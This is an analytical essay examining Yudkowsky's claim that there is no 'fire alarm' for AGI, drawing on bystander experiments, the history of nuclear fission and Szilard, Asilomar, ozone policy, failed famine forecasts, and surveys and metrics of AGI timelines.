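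Grace also asks whether the groups were wrong. Three people who each doubt that the smoke is dangerous have more evidence than one, and perhaps people on their own check too many things. There was never a fire, so the experimenters could fault the groups only by assuming that the smoke looked dangerous. Grace still finds a general bias against caution somewhat plausible, but she thinks the laboratory evidence for it is less clear than it looks.

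### The thought experiment about shared probabilities

Yudkowsky's test, in which you imagine everyone on Earth sharing your 50% estimate, is affected by whether people fail to act on smoke because they fear embarrassment or because they treat others' calm as information. The test works only if imagining this agreement removes the embarrassment without changing your estimate.

But the probability may change too. Suppose you would estimate 50% from the evidence alone, the experts you respect seem to estimate 5%, and you give their view twice the weight of your own. Your overall estimate is then 20%. When you imagine everybody agreeing on 50%, it rises to 50%. That would be a good reason to feel readier to act, even if you didn't care what anyone thought of you.

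Yudkowsky could reply that he meant 50% as your final estimate, with other people's opinions already counted. On that reading, he is right that their agreement gives you no new information about the date. But many people who try the test will not know whether their number is a final estimate or a first impression.

Two narrower versions would help tell the explanations apart. In one, everyone's opinions stay as they are, but you can act in secret, for example by giving money anonymously. If your reluctance disappears, you were afraid of looking foolish. In the other, a secret ballot shows you that most people also give 50%, though none has said so publicly. If that removes your reluctance, you had probably been treating their silence as evidence. The second version separates the explanations less well, because people who privately agree with you are also less likely to laugh at you.

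What would help depends on why people fail to act. If they fear ridicule, it helps to have a rule that requires them to act or a respected figure who has already spoken. If they misread others' calm, they can learn what others really think from an anonymous survey. If the survey shows that the experts are calm because they looked into the matter separately and found little to worry about, the right response is to worry less.

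### How fire alarms get people out

Yudkowsky's comparison also depends on fire alarms making it socially acceptable to leave. Grace's main objection is that people often ignore alarms. In the filmed smoke experiment, the participant who sat among actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then moved quickly when a person in a vest told them to go.

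She also describes a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Ed Galea, an evacuation expert, said that customers who had paid for their meals could see the smoke and hear the alarms, but felt they had time to finish eating. Grace is not sure how well supported this explanation is, or whether the alarm came early enough to save them. Some of her other evidence is Twitter posts about people ignoring alarms, and a reader pointed out that the alarms may have been drills in student dormitories, where ignoring them can be sensible.

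Her second objection is that an alarm can hardly create common knowledge of a fire, since Yudkowsky says that alarms seldom mean fire. At most, everyone learns that there is a small chance of fire, and each person still has to judge whether that is worth leaving for, at the risk of being laughed at. Nor can an alarm create common knowledge that leaving is respectable, because people sometimes ignore alarms, so nobody who hears one can be sure that everyone else thinks so. But Yudkowsky doesn't need common knowledge in this strict sense, because an alarm that makes ridicule unlikely would serve his purpose nearly as well.

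Grace guesses that alarms save lives largely by reaching people who are asleep or too far away to notice the smoke. Alarms also get people to leave when they are certain there is no fire, because the noise is unpleasant and authorities enforce the evacuation. At a university, for instance, anyone who stays inside may end up arguing with campus police or the fire brigade. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that habit also plays a part, since schools drill children to respond to alarms. An alarm also lets people get up and look for a fire without asking their friends to trust their sense of smell.

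Most of these give people a reason to leave other than fear, so they can go without losing face. They also come in degrees, and people can build them deliberately. For example, a company could give a safety officer the power to halt a project, and the officer could use it without worldwide agreement that AGI is near. Grace suggests writing cautious rules well in advance, when proposing them doesn't look like panic. If she is right, institutions could do much of what an alarm would do, even if Yudkowsky is correct that no advance in AI will serve as one.

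That would leave two difficulties. First, an authority that orders people out may know no more than they do. Grace admits that a university that sometimes made its researchers drop everything for AI risk would be no better informed than anyone else. Second, somebody has to build the mechanism. A critic of her article argued that people seldom set up such signals before a disaster, so it is bad news that most dangers lack one, even if that is normal. Grace sees more hope in gradual concern and has historical examples to support this view.

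### From a waiting room to a public dispute

Latané and Darley's participants were strangers who had six minutes to react to the smoke, while the dispute about AGI has gone on for years among people who publish their arguments and answer each other by name. The hardest thing in the smoke room was to be the first to react, and many people have already said publicly that AGI is dangerous. Grace thinks even one ally can make a large difference. She points to film of Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which actors give an obviously wrong answer and a participant who has been going along with them gives the right one once somebody else does. As the worried group grows, its members can win approval from each other, and joining it starts to look more like taking a side than being afraid.

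This suggests that the smoke experiment describes the early stages of a public concern better than the later ones. It may still apply in particular places, such as a company meeting where nobody has raised the subject, or a government department whose staff don't know what their colleagues think.

Time and conversation don't always correct pluralistic ignorance, however. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) studied drinking among university students, who live alongside each other for years. They assigned new students to discuss either pluralistic ignorance or how individuals make decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, the students who had discussed pluralistic ignorance reported drinking significantly less than the others. Other results suggested that they also felt less bound by the drinking norm. The students reported their own drinking, so the size of the change is uncertain, but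 the study suggests that a false impression of what others think can persist among people who talk often, and that a discussion can reduce its influence.

Researchers could test Yudkowsky's diagnosis directly by asking people how worried they are about AI risk and how worried they think their colleagues are. If AI researchers regularly underestimated each other's concern, the diagnosis would have much better support than it gets from the smoke-filled room experiment. The same questions could reveal the opposite error among people who work on AI risk, who might privately doubt that AGI is close and wrongly suppose that everyone around them is sure. Surveys that collect only researchers' own forecasts can't detect either error.

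## Historical cases: flight, fission and risks caught early

Besides the bystander experiments, Yudkowsky cites powered flight and nuclear fission as evidence, saying that leading experts thought both were remote or impossible only a few years before they arrived.

### What the experts said

Yudkowsky relies on remarks by three men. Wilbur Wright recalled his in a 1908 speech, which appears in the collection *Aviation Quotations*. The physicist Ernest Rutherford gave his opinion in a public talk that the journal *Nature* summarised. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor, made his remark in private. We know of it because the physicist Leo Szilard described it about twenty years later in the recordings that became Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968).

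Fermi was discussing a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split more nuclei.

| Who and when | Wording | Record | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright, 1901 | "men would not fly for 50 years" | His own speech in Paris, 5 November 1908 | First powered flights on 17 December 1903, about two years later |
| Rutherford, 11 September 1933 | Hopes of power from transmuting atoms are "the merest moonshine" | Summary in *Nature* five days later | First chain reaction on 2 December 1942, nine years later |
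| Fermi, around January 1939 | A "remote possibility", meaning 10% | Szilard's recollection | The same chain reaction, nearly four years later |

Wright told this self-deprecating story while accepting a gold medal, so he may have exaggerated the fifty-year forecast. If he did say it, one of the people who knew most about flight was wrong by a factor of about twenty. But he and his brother kept working despite the forecast.

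The Wrights' later progress is better evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that outsiders can't see what the leading project can do. According to American Heritage, by October 1905 they had an aeroplane that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, but the press and public still did not know of them. The Wrights did not fly in public until 1908.

Yudkowsky says that Rutherford dismissed net energy from fission, but nobody discovered fission until December 1938. Rutherford was talking about the ways of transmuting atoms that physicists had in 1933, and those never became a source of power. His mistake was to extend the judgement indefinitely. A biography quoted by Szilard's editors reports Rutherford as saying that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent. This supports Yudkowsky's premise that present difficulty is weak evidence about future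 tools, but the nine years until the first self-sustaining chain reaction in 1942 were a fairly long time in which to notice a change.

Fermi's case is harder to interpret. Szilard had asked a more prestigious colleague, Isidor Rabi, to warn Fermi that a chain reaction might be possible. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said there was a remote possibility that splitting uranium released neutrons and that a chain reaction could then be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote if we may die of it.

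Yudkowsky's 2017 essay restates Fermi's 10% estimate as the equivalent 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky uses the conversation as an example of somebody underestimating a small chance of a large impact. He may be right about Fermi, but one success doesn't prove a 10% forecast wrong, since about one in ten such forecasts should come true.

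Rabi's reply supports a different lesson, that a 10% chance of a chain reaction was enough to act on, even without a date or Fermi's agreement that one was likely. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws a similar lesson and adds a sensible limit, that a sufficiently remote possibility would not be worth thinking about.

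Fermi also revised his view quickly. The historian Spencer Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that a news service quoted Fermi on 24 February 1939 as saying a chain reaction was certainly possible. By mid-March, he and Szilard had evidence that fission releases neutrons. They estimated about two per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely feasible. In April a French team published an estimate of three to four, and scientists in Britain and Germany took the matter to their governments, more than six years before Hiroshima.

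The discovery of fission is difficult to reconcile with Yudkowsky's claim that an invention looks equally distant until very near the end, because it changed what well-informed physicists thought within weeks. They didn't all agree, though, and Fermi, Niels Bohr and the French team still doubted that a bomb was likely any time soon. The discovery was what this report calls smoke, and some people acted on it.

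(Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi saying in about 1940 that net power from fission would be fifty years off. He admits that he lost the reference, so the remark shouldn't count as evidence.)

### Szilard acts without an alarm

Szilard had started with much less evidence. He read about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers in September 1933 and, by his own account, was crossing a London street when he saw how a chain reaction might work. He didn't know which element could sustain one. But he had read H. G. Wells's novel about a war fought with atomic bombs, and he understood that a chain reaction could lead to such weapons.

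Szilard told several physicists about his idea of a nuclear chain reaction but won no support. One of them, Patrick Blackett, said he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

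Yudkowsky made much the same argument 82 years later. Szilard was right about the bomb, but his colleagues had good reasons to doubt him. His favourite candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because physicists had the mass of helium wrong. His patent relied partly on heavier kinds of neutron that nobody had shown to exist. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, he was also relatively unknown in nuclear physics. In 1935 it would have been hard to tell him apart from an inventor with a worthless idea.

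Grace wrote a 72-page case study of what Szilard's efforts achieved. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, with a warning that nobody had independently vetted them. She found that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention, and that his later attempts at secrecy did more.

The first of those attempts, in early 1939, nearly worked. Szilard and his allies persuaded Fermi to delay publishing the neutron results, and British physicists and a rival team in Washington agreed to cooperate. The French team, led by Frédéric Joliot, refused. Szilard had written to Joliot in February promising a telegram if the Americans decided on secrecy, but weeks had passed without one. A confused press report had also given the French the impression that the main result was already public in America. Their decision to publish was enough to defeat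 the plan.

Szilard tried again in 1940. Fermi had helped measure how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it absorbs very few, so carbon could be used in a reactor. When Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia University, eventually made the same request. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and relied instead on deuterium, which they could never get enough of. By the summer of 1940, a committee of physicists was screening American papers on fission before publication.

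The physicists accepted this censorship two and a half years before anyone had achieved a chain reaction, seemingly more because of the war than because of any experiment. As German troops overran France, Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, wrote that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". So even if every milestone in AI is disputed, an event outside the field could make people willing to act.

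The book's website credits Fermi with letting Szilard persuade him before the technology existed. Weart gives a more complicated account, in which Fermi went along with the majority in 1939 and with Pegram in 1940 but never liked the idea of secrecy.

Szilard's best-known success was the letter that he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. Physics World says that it eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. The letter led to a government committee on uranium, but Grace doubts that the committee caused the later acceleration. Weart describes the committee as all but inactive. As late as April 1940, the only answer Szilard got on secrecy was that the scientists might censor themselves.

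Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons. His story is good evidence that someone can foresee a danger years ahead and act without an agreed alarm, but weaker evidence that acting so early achieves much. His work before 1939 probably helped mainly by preparing him for the discovery of fission, since he had already thought about what a chain reaction would mean.

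Szilard had more success when he needed nobody else's consent. In Berlin in 1933, he kept two suitcases packed and took a nearly empty train to Vienna around the beginning of April. The next day the same train was overcrowded, and the Nazis stopped it at the frontier and interrogated the passengers. He concluded that to succeed you only have to be "one day earlier than most people". Being a day early was enough to escape by train, but restricting nuclear research required years of work and the agreement of people who thought he was wrong.

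### Concern that grew by steps

Grace's 2021 reply to Yudkowsky lists other risks that people took seriously without an obvious alarm. She gives most of them only a sentence or two, but two have well-documented histories.

One case is recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium, and he postponed the experiment after colleagues raised concerns. In 1974 he and other prominent scientists publicly asked researchers to suspend certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded.

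Nobody had been harmed, and Grace notes that some scientists objected until the end, so the official rules rested on evidence that people could still dispute. It took five years to get from a private worry to those rules. It helped that few laboratories could do the work and that many depended on the same funder. The authorities later relaxed the rules as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than feared. Asilomar therefore shows scientists acting early, but it probably did not avert a catastrophe.

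The ozone layer is a more mixed case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Grace thinks the nearest thing to a fire alarm was a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, which found strong support for their hypothesis. She points out that the academy investigated because some people were already worried. The United States and a few other countries then banned most CFC sprays.

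All this happened before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in May 1985. Governments had signed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer two months earlier, but it didn't require them to cut CFCs until the Montreal Protocol added limits in 1987. Some countries had imposed bans on arguable evidence, but binding international limits came only after a dramatic observation.

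Yudkowsky could fairly object that both cases were easier than AGI. Biologists could already do the experiments that worried them, and chemists could measure CFCs in the air. Ozone loss also built up over decades, so governments that acted late could still prevent most of the damage. If AGI is dangerous as soon as it exists, people will have no comparable period to respond to partial harm.

Grace also suggests that the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 was a natural moment for everyone to take nuclear weapons seriously together, but it wasn't obvious what the equivalent of leaving the building would be. Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki. People may still disagree about how to respond even when an event leaves no doubt that a danger is real.

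### A warning that failed

Szilard's warning is famous partly because he was right. In the late 1960s, other writers issued equally urgent warnings that turned out to be wrong. William and Paul Paddock's *Famine 1975!* (1967) predicted mass starvation by the mid-1970s. The biologist Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began.

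Serious famines occurred in the 1970s, including one in Bangladesh in 1974, but none came close to that scale. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s as farmers adopted new varieties and used more fertiliser and irrigation.

It is hard to defend Ehrlich's failed warning by saying that it prompted the action that prevented the disaster, because he had said that no new programme could prevent it. The plant breeding behind the new wheat had also begun in Mexico in the 1940s, so the warnings of the late 1960s didn't prompt it. The breeding is a good example of slow protective work that started long before the emergency.

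Acting on these forecasts could have done great harm. Urgency can make drastic policies look necessary, as well as cautious ones. The Paddocks thought American food aid should go only to countries it could save, and they put India among those it couldn't. If the United States had followed their advice, it would have withheld food from a country that was about to grow much more of its own.

The forecasters did give dates, so by 1980 anyone could see that they had been wrong.

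### What a fair sample would need

Yudkowsky chose inventions that surprised experts, so his examples can't show how often experts are surprised. Lists of bad predictions have the same problem, because they leave out sceptics who were right. Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* includes Wright's remark and a 1903 New York Times editorial suggesting that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years.

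Aviation Quotations, a broader collection, contains errors in both directions. The astronomer Joseph de Lalande declared in May 1782 that people could not possibly rise into the air and float there. Eighteen months later, two men did so in a balloon near Paris. The aviation pioneer George Cayley wrote in 1809, 94 years before the Wrights' first powered flight, that he felt perfectly confident people would soon travel by air with their families and goods.

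Yudkowsky anticipates part of this objection. He argues that experts say "fifty years" both when a technology is fifty years away and when it is two years away, so you learn little from the statement. He doesn't claim that a technology usually arrives soon after someone says it is fifty years off.

Testing whether expert opinion is informative requires knowing how often experts call a technology distant when it is close, and how often they do so when it is distant. Suppose 20% of technologies will arrive within five years, and experts say "decades away" about 95% of the distant ones and 60% of the close ones. When you hear "decades away", your estimate that the technology is close should fall from 20% to about 14%, so their opinion is not very informative. But if they say it about only 10% of the close ones, your estimate should fall to under 3%, and their opinion is very informative. The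 cases of Wright and Fermi don't show which of these situations you are in.

A fair study would start with the technologies people were discussing at some past date, including those that never arrived. It would collect forecasts recorded at the time, from both leading and average researchers, and check them at fixed intervals. It would count forecasts that predicted arrival too early as carefully as those that wrongly said a technology would never arrive. It would treat warnings about danger the same way, and include the famine forecasts as well as Szilard's warnings.

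In a 1967 book, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. The forecasting researcher Richard Albright assessed the list in 2002, and a panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, but less than half of those in other fields. Since Kahn and Wiener listed things they expected, the result mostly measures how often forecasters are too optimistic and gives little evidence of how often an invention surprises people in its own field.

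In 2020, AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in several dozen technological trends. It found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each advanced some measure by more than a century's worth of progress at the previous pace. But the researchers chose some of the trends because people had suggested there might be a jump in them, so the study can't give a reliable rate of jumps for technology in general. A jump also need not surprise the people who cause it. The physicists at Los Alamos had been working on the atomic bomb for more than two years when the first one exploded.

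## Surveys and forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Yudkowsky writes that people can rarely confidently predict the timing of a big invention more than a year or two ahead. He could mean that nobody can name the year AGI will arrive, or that nobody can give a probability worth acting on. Hazard-rate calculations need a probability but not a date, so they still work if he is right only about dates.

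Part of his evidence is a survey that Grace led in 2016 and published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). It covered 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences.

### Tasks and occupations

Grace's team asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance within 44 years. The team asked others, chosen at random, the same question about every occupation instead of every task, and their answers gave a 50% chance within 121 years.

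Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yudkowsky concludes that the researchers had no way to estimate the numbers they gave and were guided by a sense of what sounds respectable.

A reader of the essay offered a more mundane explanation in the comments. The researchers who were asked about all occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that machines would take over especially late and give a date for it. Because they had given each job a later date than the one before, they may have felt that "all occupations" had to come later still. The reader still thought the gap showed how little time people had spent on their answers.

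The gap has persisted in every later round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the figures for the first three rounds. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the fourth, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that round's medians.

| Answers collected | Researchers | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
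|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

This doesn't settle whether the reader was right, because the 2022 and 2023 surveys kept the questions about single occupations in the same place. Another difference between the two versions is that only the one about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They could test the reader's explanation by asking half of the respondents about all occupations before any single one.

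Another result supports Yudkowsky's complaint more clearly. In 2023, the team asked some people for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and asked others for the chance that this would happen within 10, 20 or 50 years. Both groups were asked about the same event, but the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

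The published medians also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

But the medians exaggerate how much the wording matters for decisions about the next decade or so. In the 2023 round, the answers about occupations gave a 10% chance by 2037. The answers about tasks gave 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which is roughly 30% by 2037 if you draw a straight line between them. The average hazard rates to 2037 are therefore about 0.8% and 2.5% a year. A threefold difference can change a decision, but it is much easier to work with than the 69-year difference between the medians.

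### How far the dates have moved

The forecast date for every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months, and another five years in the next 14 months.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the forecast date for AGI moved 13 years earlier, but forecasts of narrower achievements barely changed. Both surveys included 32 of these achievements, such as folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. On average their dates moved one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Smaller shifts would be expected because these achievements were closer than AGI, but it is hard to see how anyone who built an AGI forecast from forecasts like these would have moved it by 13 years. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and it may have changed researchers' general impression of the field more than it changed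 any calculation.

The researchers haven't always been too pessimistic, either. For 15 of the 18 achievements in the 2016 survey, the later rounds gave later dates.

The fourth round came out in September 2026, when its answers were already 21 months old. According to Portfolio, the team invited 19,874 people and about 10% replied. Portfolio also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies have been publishing less in the places where the team looked for names. This gap is important if Yudkowsky is right that the date depends on the best-informed people.

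The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports newer forecasts, from April and May 2026. The institute surveys a panel of AI experts as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Together, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050.

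Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, have moved much further. In 2020, the median forecast for the first general AI system was 2062, or 42 years away, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). By July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median of October 2032, or about six years away, from about 1,900 forecasters.

| Who answered, and when | What counts as AGI | 50% chance by |
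|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same for every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
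| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test, exams and programming problems, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | A weaker set of tests, including Winograd schemas | August 2028 |

Different definitions explain some of the disagreement. A machine could pass every test on the Metaculus list and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant. But the institute's definition excludes physical work, which should make it easier to meet than "every task", and its experts still gave a later date than the AI researchers did.

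The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has revised its dates in both directions. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI take over programming in early 2027. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model. In April 2026 it moved the dates earlier. These forecasters study the question full time and publish their reasoning, yet their estimates shifted by years within a few months.

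People who answer the same question at the same time also disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the institute's 2025 panel, which estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at about 81% or higher, and another quarter at 30% or lower.

People inside the industry expect faster progress than outsiders. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. It found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. We would expect such a gap if Yudkowsky's premise about the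 best-informed few is right. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and its staff profit if investors share that expectation.

The latest poll raises the possibility that people will disagree about the date of AGI even after it has arrived. In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five, and 4% thought it impossible. The sample is too small to show much about the field as a whole. But the respondents disagreed about whether AGI already existed even though Cybernews had given them a definition, roughly a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual work.

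### The two-year question

Two panellists gave Yudkowsky an example of something AI would not do within two years, and both turned out to be right.

Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017 that the forecast about Winograd schemas had about a year left. When that time was up, the best published scores were still around 70%. In 2019, *WinoGrande*, a paper by Sakaguchi and colleagues, reported a score of 90% on the original questions, using a language model trained on a much larger collection of similar puzzles. On a harder set, which the researchers had filtered to remove accidental clues, the best model scored 79% and people scored 94%. The researchers asked whether such models had acquired common sense or merely exploited flaws in the tests.

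An expert could safely say that the feat would not happen within two years, but it happened within about three. People could then reasonably argue that the test had been easier than it looked, as Yudkowsky had said they would after any milestone.

The robot took longer. In January 2026 the robotics company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher with nobody controlling it. A manufacturer's video doesn't show how often the robot fails or breaks a plate, but the two-year forecast was right by a wide margin.

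Two correct answers are a very small sample, and Yudkowsky was more interested in the silence that came before them. The answers suggest that researchers can sometimes say what is out of reach in the near term when someone makes them think about it, but we can't learn much about AGI from either.

Forecasters also predict some quantities fairly well a year ahead. The website AI Digest asked people to predict several measures of AI progress for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue, and too high on public attention to AI.

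Predicting what AI won't be able to do soon has become harder since 2017. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher writes that it is now very hard to find concrete tasks that colleagues are sure AI won't do soon. Some of them say AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon, but they seem to live as they did before.

Sarah Constantin, who worked on applications of machine learning, replied to the essay in 2017 and tried to supply the kind of model that Yudkowsky said was missing. She thought AGI was probably further away than he did, for three reasons:

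- On most benchmarks, performance improved in line with computing power, so it was unclear how much better the methods had become.
- AI systems were very bad at applying what they had learned from one problem to another.
- She expected intelligence to need something more conceptual than the pattern recognition of neural networks.

She admitted that her guesses about dates contradicted each other, but she was confident that AGI would not arrive within five to ten years using only ideas researchers had already published. Another reader asked what "confident" meant, since someone who spread the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the next century would already give it less than a 10% chance in that period.

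Constantin's ten-year forecast runs until October 2027. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, four months before she wrote, so progress since then has needed fewer new concepts than she expected. Whether her forecast fails may depend on what people agree to call AGI and whether they count later training methods as new ideas.

She also doubted that secret projects were far ahead of published research, because new papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her. If hidden research were far ahead, she would have expected a different pattern, unless the secretive researchers were unusually strategic about what they released. This was reasonable evidence in 2017, but it is weaker now that the leading companies publish less.

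### The Olympiad forecasts

Yudkowsky did estimate the chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The question came up in late 2021, when he discussed the pace of AI progress with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected it to be smoother and easier to extrapolate than Yudkowsky did. In a February 2022 post, Christiano recorded his own estimate as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%.

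In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Neither solved the hardest problem. Paul Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving it at less than 4%.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better, though he had also given the event a low probability. Under the usual scoring method, when something happens that one person thought twice as likely as the other did, the odds that his view is the better one double. Christiano had said beforehand that this outcome would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, which means the same doubling. Someone who had trusted the two equally would now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one.

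Christiano also said in advance that he expected a gold medal at the Olympiad to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25% to about 40%. Writing down the size of a revision beforehand makes it harder to explain the milestone away afterwards, but only for the person who does it. Someone who had never expected the Olympiad to be difficult could see the same result and leave their forecast unchanged.

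### METR's task lengths as a gauge

In 2017 there was no scale for tracking AI's general progress from year to year. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, now has one that forecasters use heavily. Its staff time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, run AI models on the same tasks, and fit a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which, according to the curve, it succeeds half the time.

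METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has a time horizon of about 12 hours, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

That rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI progress stays equally unclear until AGI arrives. But the measure has at least four limitations.

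First, METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so since the spring of 2026 the measure has been least informative about the most capable models.

The growth rate also depends on which years you include. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, which is less than two years at the faster rate and nearly four at the slower one.

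A third difficulty is that a 50% success rate is too low for most work. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey in April 2026, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was only 1.5 hours.

Finally, nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AGI, or whether success on software tasks carries over to other work. METR can measure how quickly AI is improving on its tasks but, as Yudkowsky expected, not how far AI is from AGI.

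A smooth average can also hide sudden changes in particular skills, so a dangerous ability could appear abruptly while the average stays on trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, and the report says it is not yet clear whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

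Even when experts have a measure of AI progress to work from, their long-range forecasts fit poorly with their short-range ones. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert predicted an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert predicted 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. The experts may expect progress to slow sharply, and medians for two questions needn't reflect any one person's view. But Yudkowsky would expect this mismatch if people extrapolate trends when forecasting months ahead and rely on intuition when forecasting years ahead.

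### Dates and probabilities

Yudkowsky's claim holds up well if it is about dates. Nobody has shown that they can predict the year AGI will arrive. Median forecasts range from 2028, for the weaker of the two Metaculus tests, to 2098. Asking the question in a different form can double the expected wait, and full-time forecasters change their estimates by years.

The claim that nobody can give a useful probability is much harder to defend. Yudkowsky made his own Olympiad estimate more than three years ahead, and it was more informative than a refusal to answer. The AGI forecasts are much less reliable, but they still narrow the range of plausible probabilities. The answers about occupations, which give the latest dates, put the chance at about 10% by 2037. Metaculus users put it above 50% by the end of 2032. Converted to constant hazard rates, these forecasts are a little under 1% and about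 11% a year.

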